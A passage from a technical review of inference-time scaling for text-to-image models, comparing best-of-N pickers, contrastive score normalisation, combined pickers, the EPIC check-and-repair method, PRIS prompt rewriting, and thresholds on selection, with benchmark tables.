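where the sum runs over the m contrasting prompts and the temperature τ sets how much small differences count. The result is close to 1 only if the image fits the requested prompt clearly better than the alternatives. If an image gets the same bonus under every prompt, say for being vivid, the bonus multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally and cancels.

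Kim and colleagues give the raw scores of two images under five prompts. These are BLIP-2's.

| Prompt | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| a deer and an orange (requested) | 0.407 | 0.411 |
| a deer | 0.347 | 0.432 |
| a deer and two oranges | 0.391 | 0.388 |
| a deer-like orange | 0.394 | 0.372 |
| an orange-like deer | 0.391 | 0.394 |

The second image has the higher raw BLIP-2 score, but the first has the higher new score. With an illustrative temperature of 0.01, the first image's new score is 1/(1 + e^−6 + e^−1.6 + e^−1.3 + e^−1.6) = 0.60. The second image's is 1/(1 + e^2.1 + e^−2.3 + e^−3.9 + e^−1.7) = 0.11, which is low mostly because "a deer" fits that image better than the full prompt does.

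The published table includes no human judgement of either image, but the first is probably correct, because BLIP-2, CLIP and ImageReward all score the second higher for "a deer" than for the full prompt, as one would expect if the orange were missing. Normalisation can also hurt, as the PickScore results show. PickScore's raw score for the full prompt is higher for the first image (0.232) than for the second (0.228), but it scores the first image even higher for "a deer and two oranges". After normalisation at the same temperature, the first image therefore scores slightly lower than the second (0.305 against 0.311).

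The contrasting prompts have to be close to the original. For counts, a simple rule changes the number and keeps the object the same. For more complicated prompts, GPT-4 writes the contrasts after seeing examples of common generator failures. Averaged over the whole dataset, normalising PickScore with random prompts lowered its AUROC from 0.764 to 0.641, while normalising with GPT-4's contrasts raised it to 0.780. Adding a second picker raised it further to 0.822, a larger gain than the contrasts gave.

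The full method, with both pickers, gains most over PickScore on counting, where its average precision among the top five images is 0.877 against 0.711. It also scores higher on two-object prompts (0.944 to 0.848) and mixed prompts (0.841 to 0.779). Kim and colleagues tuned the temperature on the same benchmark, which inflates these figures somewhat. Even so, the difference is striking on the 49 prompts for five or six objects, where PickScore's AUROC is below 0.5 on 14 prompts and TextNorm's is below 0.5 on only one, the prompt for six cats.

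Swapped colours are harder. If a picker gives "a red cube and a blue sphere" and its colour-swapped version the same score, and that version is the only contrast, every image gets exactly 0.5. The contrasts must also include the swap. The four examples shown to GPT-4 for "A blue bird and a brown bear" all replace the bird with a second bear, and none swaps the colours, though the example for positions does include a reversal. TextNorm may still help, because it partly turns choosing between images into choosing between captions, which CLIP did better on Winoground. But the dataset has too few colour and spatial prompts to settle this.

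In the human comparisons described earlier, the images TextNorm picked from 256 candidates still matched the prompt better than those the other pickers chose. Their image quality was similar to or slightly worse than that of the images ImageReward and PickScore picked, and better than that of the images CLIP and BLIP-2 picked.

### Combining pickers

TextNorm combines its two pickers, ImageReward and PickScore, by averaging their normalised scores. On the counting and mixed prompts it also subtracts a penalty for disagreement. For k pickers with scores r₁, …, r_k and mean r̄, the combined score is

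r̄ − λ × (1/k) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)²,

where λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose two pickers give one candidate 0.90 and 0.50, and another candidate 0.69 and 0.69. A plain average prefers the first, by 0.70 to 0.69. With λ = 1, the first loses its variance of 0.04 and drops to 0.66, so the second wins.

The disagreement penalty guards against choosing an image that only one picker overrates. It doesn't help when both pickers overrate an image with a misbinding, because their scores agree, and it also penalizes a true match that only one picker scores highly.

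Whether even a plain average helps depends on two things, which a simple model makes clear. Let matches outscore errors by d₁ standard deviations on average under one picker and by d₂ under the other, and let ρ be the correlation between the pickers' noise. The sum of the two scores then separates matches from errors by

d = (d₁ + d₂) / √(2 + 2ρ).

Adding the scores of two equally good pickers separates true matches from the other candidates 41% better than either score alone if their noise is unrelated, and no better if their noise is identical. If one picker is weaker, adding its score can make the separation worse than using the better picker alone. With unrelated noise, the sum beats the better picker only if the weaker one separates the groups at least 41% as well. With a noise correlation of 0.5, that threshold rises to 73%.

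Bhatnagar tried combining the InternVL3.5-8B picker with a strong second model and with a weak one. The strong one was Qwen3-VL-8B, the study's VLM judge, which checks each part of the prompt with separate questions. Bhatnagar put the two models' scores on the same scale within each prompt and added them. Because Qwen3-VL-8B was now helping to pick the images, only the detector judge could grade the result. By that judge's measure, the share of true matches at best-of-16 rose from 60.8% to 64.7%.

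However, Qwen3-VL on its own reached 64.0%, so switching pickers gave nearly all of the improvement, and combining the two added only 0.7 points. The formula predicts a small gain when two VLMs make overlapping mistakes, and the false passes described earlier suggest that these two do. It's less clear why Qwen3-VL was the better picker, because the two pickers used different questions as well as different models.

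Adding PickScore to InternVL3.5 lowered the match rate under the two-judge rule from 58.8% to about 51%, not far above the 46.5% for PickScore alone. Adding CLIPScore as well made no further difference. PickScore partly measures how attractive an image is, which is mostly noise on these prompts. Nobody has checked the combined picks by hand.

When a dedicated tool can check what the prompt asks for, using it as the picker can work better than any of these mixtures. Bhatnagar used a text-reading program as the picker on 200 prompts that asked for written text in the image. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium then needed 5.6 candidates to match a single image from its RL-trained version, close to the 3.3 needed with a perfect picker. With the ordinary VLM picker, 32 candidates were not enough. A VLM judged these images, again without a human check.

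### Checking each requirement and repairing the image

Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, use dedicated tools for the whole prompt, and use the results to decide what to do next instead of only ranking images. Their method works as follows:

1. A VLM turns the prompt into a fixed list of requirements, such as counts, attributes, positions and things that must be absent. It also writes several rewordings of the prompt.
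2. The generator draws an image from one of the rewordings.
3. Separate tools check each requirement. An object detector counts, the outlines and estimated depth of the objects settle positions, and an image-text score on each object's crop checks its attributes. Each requirement comes out as satisfied, violated or uncertain.
4. If every requirement is satisfied, the program returns the image. In limited cases, a VLM can overrule the tools on a requirement that keeps failing.
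5. Otherwise the program edits the image or draws a new one, and goes back to step 3. After 32 runs of the generator or editor, it returns the best image so far.

The program edits an image to change an attribute, or to add or remove objects when the right kinds are already there. It draws a new image when earlier edits have failed or when an object is in the wrong position, because fixing a position usually requires a new layout.

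Repair keeps the parts of an image that are already right, which matters more as prompts get longer. Suppose each requirement holds 80% of the time, independently of the others. With three requirements, 51% of images are fully correct, so getting one by redrawing takes about two runs on average. With ten requirements, only 11% are correct, and it takes about nine. Suppose also that an edit fixes a failed requirement half the time and never damages anything else. Drawing one image and repairing it then takes an average of 2.2 runs for three requirements and 5 for ten. Repair therefore takes fewer runs than redrawing for long prompts with local errors, but not for short prompts, or where edits rarely work or tend to break something else.

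EPIC does much better than best-of-32 on the long prompts of GenEval 2. The table also includes RAISE, an earlier method that edits and redraws images, and versions of EPIC with one part removed. The first column shows the benchmark's score for whole prompts, which is not a match rate.

| Method | Whole prompts | Single requirements | Runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image from FLUX.2-Klein-9B | 34.2 | 79.1 | 1 |
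| Best-of-32, with the VLM NVILA as picker | 41.6 | 82.4 | 32 |
| RAISE | 52.2 | 86.3 | 19.8 |
| EPIC | 71.5 | 90.3 | 13.6 |
| EPIC without editing | 64.0 | 89.2 | 18.9 |
| EPIC without drawing new images | 64.0 | 87.4 | 17.0 |
| EPIC with a VLM instead of the tools | 63.7 | 87.7 | 5.8 |
| EPIC without rewordings | 59.7 | 86.7 | 17.8 |

In the row without editing, EPIC only generates images and checks them, yet it scores 22 points higher than best-of-32 with fewer images. Most of EPIC's lead must therefore come from stricter checks, more varied prompts or both, rather than from repair. The comparison can't separate the effects of checks and prompts because best-of-32 used a different picker.

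The advantage mostly disappears on other prompts. On 600 natural-language prompts, EPIC scored 83.3%, compared with 81.1% for a single image and 85.2% for RAISE, and none of the differences involving EPIC was statistically significant. On DrawBench, EPIC raised the average VQAScore from 0.856 to 0.896. In the only human evaluation of EPIC, people compared its DrawBench images with those of four other methods, including single images and best-of-32. Counting ties as half, they preferred EPIC's images for matching the prompt in 46.7% to 54.1% of cases, and none of those differences was significant.

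Part of the problem is that the list of requirements is sometimes incomplete. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol audited the lists and found them complete for 97.6% of GenEval 2 prompts but only 73.5% of DrawBench prompts. It also audited the checks on both benchmarks. When the tools marked a requirement as satisfied, they were right 91.7% of the time, but they recognised only 61.8% of the requirements that were satisfied. If these misses were independent, an image that met five requirements would pass all five checks only 9% of the time. The misses probably cluster, so the true figure should be higher, but EPIC must still use many runs on images that were already correct.

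When an object is in the wrong position, it may also be better to refine the image than to draw a new one. On Bhatnagar's position prompts, often none of the eight fresh images was correct. Bhatnagar cites work in which refining one image step by step, guided by a VLM, beat drawing separate images on spatial prompts.

### Rewriting the prompt when the candidates share a failure

If every candidate fails in the same way, neither a better picker nor a larger N helps much. Asked for "a shoe with no laces, standing alone", a generator may put laces on every shoe it draws. Kim, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt Design for Inference-time Scaling in Text-to-Visual Generation*, propose a method called PRIS that looks for such shared failures and rewrites the prompt. With a budget of 20 images, it works like this:

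1. PRIS draws ten images and checks each element of the prompt in each of them.
2. It keeps the five images that together cover the most elements.
3. If fewer than half of the five show some element, PRIS treats that as a shared failure, and a VLM rewrites the prompt to stress the missing element.
4. PRIS draws ten more images from the rewritten prompts, reusing the starting noise of the five it kept, and ranks the results.

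To check an element of the prompt, a VLM describes the image and then compares the description with the element. If the description doesn't mention the element, the VLM answers an open question about the image. This avoids yes-or-no questions, which VLMs tend to answer with "yes". When a prompt required a fork not made of wood, best-of-N kept producing wooden forks, and PRIS solved the problem by changing the prompt to specify a silver one.

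The next table shows results for FLUX.1-dev on 320 *GenAI-Bench* prompts. VQAScore guided the search, so the DA Score, which the search did not use, is the better test. The last three rows use prompts that were expanded with extra detail before any images were generated.

| Method | VQAScore | DA Score |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 0.718 | 0.681 |
| Best-of-20 | 0.783 | 0.682 |
| PRIS, 20 images | 0.854 | 0.707 |
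| One image, expanded prompt | 0.769 | 0.695 |
| Best-of-20, expanded prompt | 0.829 | 0.710 |
| PRIS, expanded prompt | 0.853 | 0.713 |

With the original prompts, best-of-20 hardly changes the DA Score, while PRIS raises it by 0.026. But best-of-20 with expanded prompts does slightly better than PRIS with the original ones, and adding PRIS to the expanded prompts gains only another 0.003. For images, most of the benefit seems to come from a more detailed prompt, and much less from knowing which failures the candidates share. Rewriting the prompt separately for each image also scored almost the same as rewriting it around shared failures (a VQAScore of 0.853 against 0.854). In video, where prompts had twice as many elements, rewriting around shared failures did clearly better (0.754 against 0.619).

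PRIS is slow because checking an image takes 41 seconds, while drawing it takes 13, according to the supplement to *Rethinking Prompt Design*. Best-of-N can draw 40 images in about the time PRIS needs for ten, but it still scored lower on VQAScore (0.790 compared with 0.834). People did not judge these images, though they did label the videos in a test of the checker. The checker chose a correct video for 76.3% of the prompts, compared with 70.0% for yes-or-no questions about each element.

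The supplement also contains one of the clearest examples of overoptimization in images. Rollover budget forcing (RBF), a search that selects among partly formed images, often produced pictures with the words of the prompt printed on them, which earned high scores. Compared with best-of-N, RBF raised VQAScore from 0.869 to 0.922 but the DA Score only from 0.704 to 0.706. Adding PRIS raised the DA Score to 0.723 and made the printed words much less common. With PRIS, the generator works from the rewritten prompt while the picker still scores against the original.

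### Limiting how strongly the picker selects

*Verifier Threshold* (Sundaresha, Haridas and colleagues, 2025) uses a score threshold to make RBF faster. RBF builds an image in steps and moves to the next step as soon as the score improves at all. The modified version moves on only when the score has risen by a set amount, so it uses more of its budget on the early steps, which fix the layout. The modified version reached the same GenEval score in a quarter to half the time.

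This saves computation but doesn't protect against misbindings. For "a photo of a bench left of a bear", ImageReward gave its highest score to an image with the bear on top of the bench, and RBF dropped an earlier image with the right layout. Requiring a larger score increase would reject such an image only if its score had risen slightly. All the tests used automatic judges.

A threshold on the finished image can reduce errors if it is set using images that the complete search would release. Yin and colleagues run the search on held-out prompts, have a separate judge grade those images, and choose the lowest threshold that keeps the estimated loss within a limit, with a margin for chance. With FLUX and N = 16 on GenEval 2, this cut the average loss of released images from 0.310 to 0.162, but fewer prompts got an image. Users see more true matches per error, but the search doesn't find more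 matches, and mistakes that the judge misses remain.

Capping N is simpler. In the three-group example, where errors dominate the top scores, a cap at N = 8 keeps the match rate at its peak of 69%. If 95% of the top-scoring images are matches, the same cap makes the match rate 15 points lower than at N = 256. Setting a separate cap for each type of prompt avoids this trade-off. If the match rate keeps rising with N for four fifths of the prompts but eventually falls for the rest, using N = 256 for the first group and N = 8 for the second gives an average match rate of 90%, compared with about 81% for the best single N.

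Choosing the cap on N takes many human labels. In the example, the match rate falls by 4.5 points between N = 8 and N = 16. The same image wins at both sizes half of the time, so comparing them on the same prompts removes some of the noise, but it still takes roughly 400 prompts before the difference is twice its standard error. Bhatnagar's study shows the danger of using fewer, though for a different setting. A shortcut that finished only the most promising of sixteen half-formed images lost 1.2 points on the 87 prompts used to choose it and 7.2 points on the 398 test prompts. In the same study, a cap on N would have gained almost nothing, because the match rate barely fell within 32 candidates.

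With enough labels, it's better to correct the scores than to cap N. In the example, someone who knew each group's share of matches would rank the middle group first. The match rate would then be 77% at N = 8, reach 80% at N = 16 and stay there. The high-group images that cause the problem are rare, though. A random sample of 1,000 candidates would include only about 20 of them, so it makes more sense to label the winners of large searches.

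Softened best-of-N chooses at random among the candidates, with better odds for higher scores. How well it works depends on those odds. If each image's chance is proportional to its score (0, 1 or 2 in the example), then with hundreds of candidates the match rate is about

(0.30 × 1 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 2 × 0.25) / (0.30 × 1 + 0.02 × 2) = 74%.

This beats the best cap. But if the chances grow exponentially with the score, the rate never gets above 55%, however fast they grow, because growth slow enough to limit the high group also lets through many low-scoring images. Under both rules, the rate levels off as N grows instead of collapsing.

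The earlier evidence on softened and regularised selection came from language models and robot actions. For images, Kim, Xu and colleagues tested DAS, which steers images during generation and was designed to avoid overoptimization. On SD-XL, it reached a DA Score of 0.671, compared with 0.663 for best-of-N. The search used only eight images per prompt, far fewer than the hundreds at which a reversal would be most likely.
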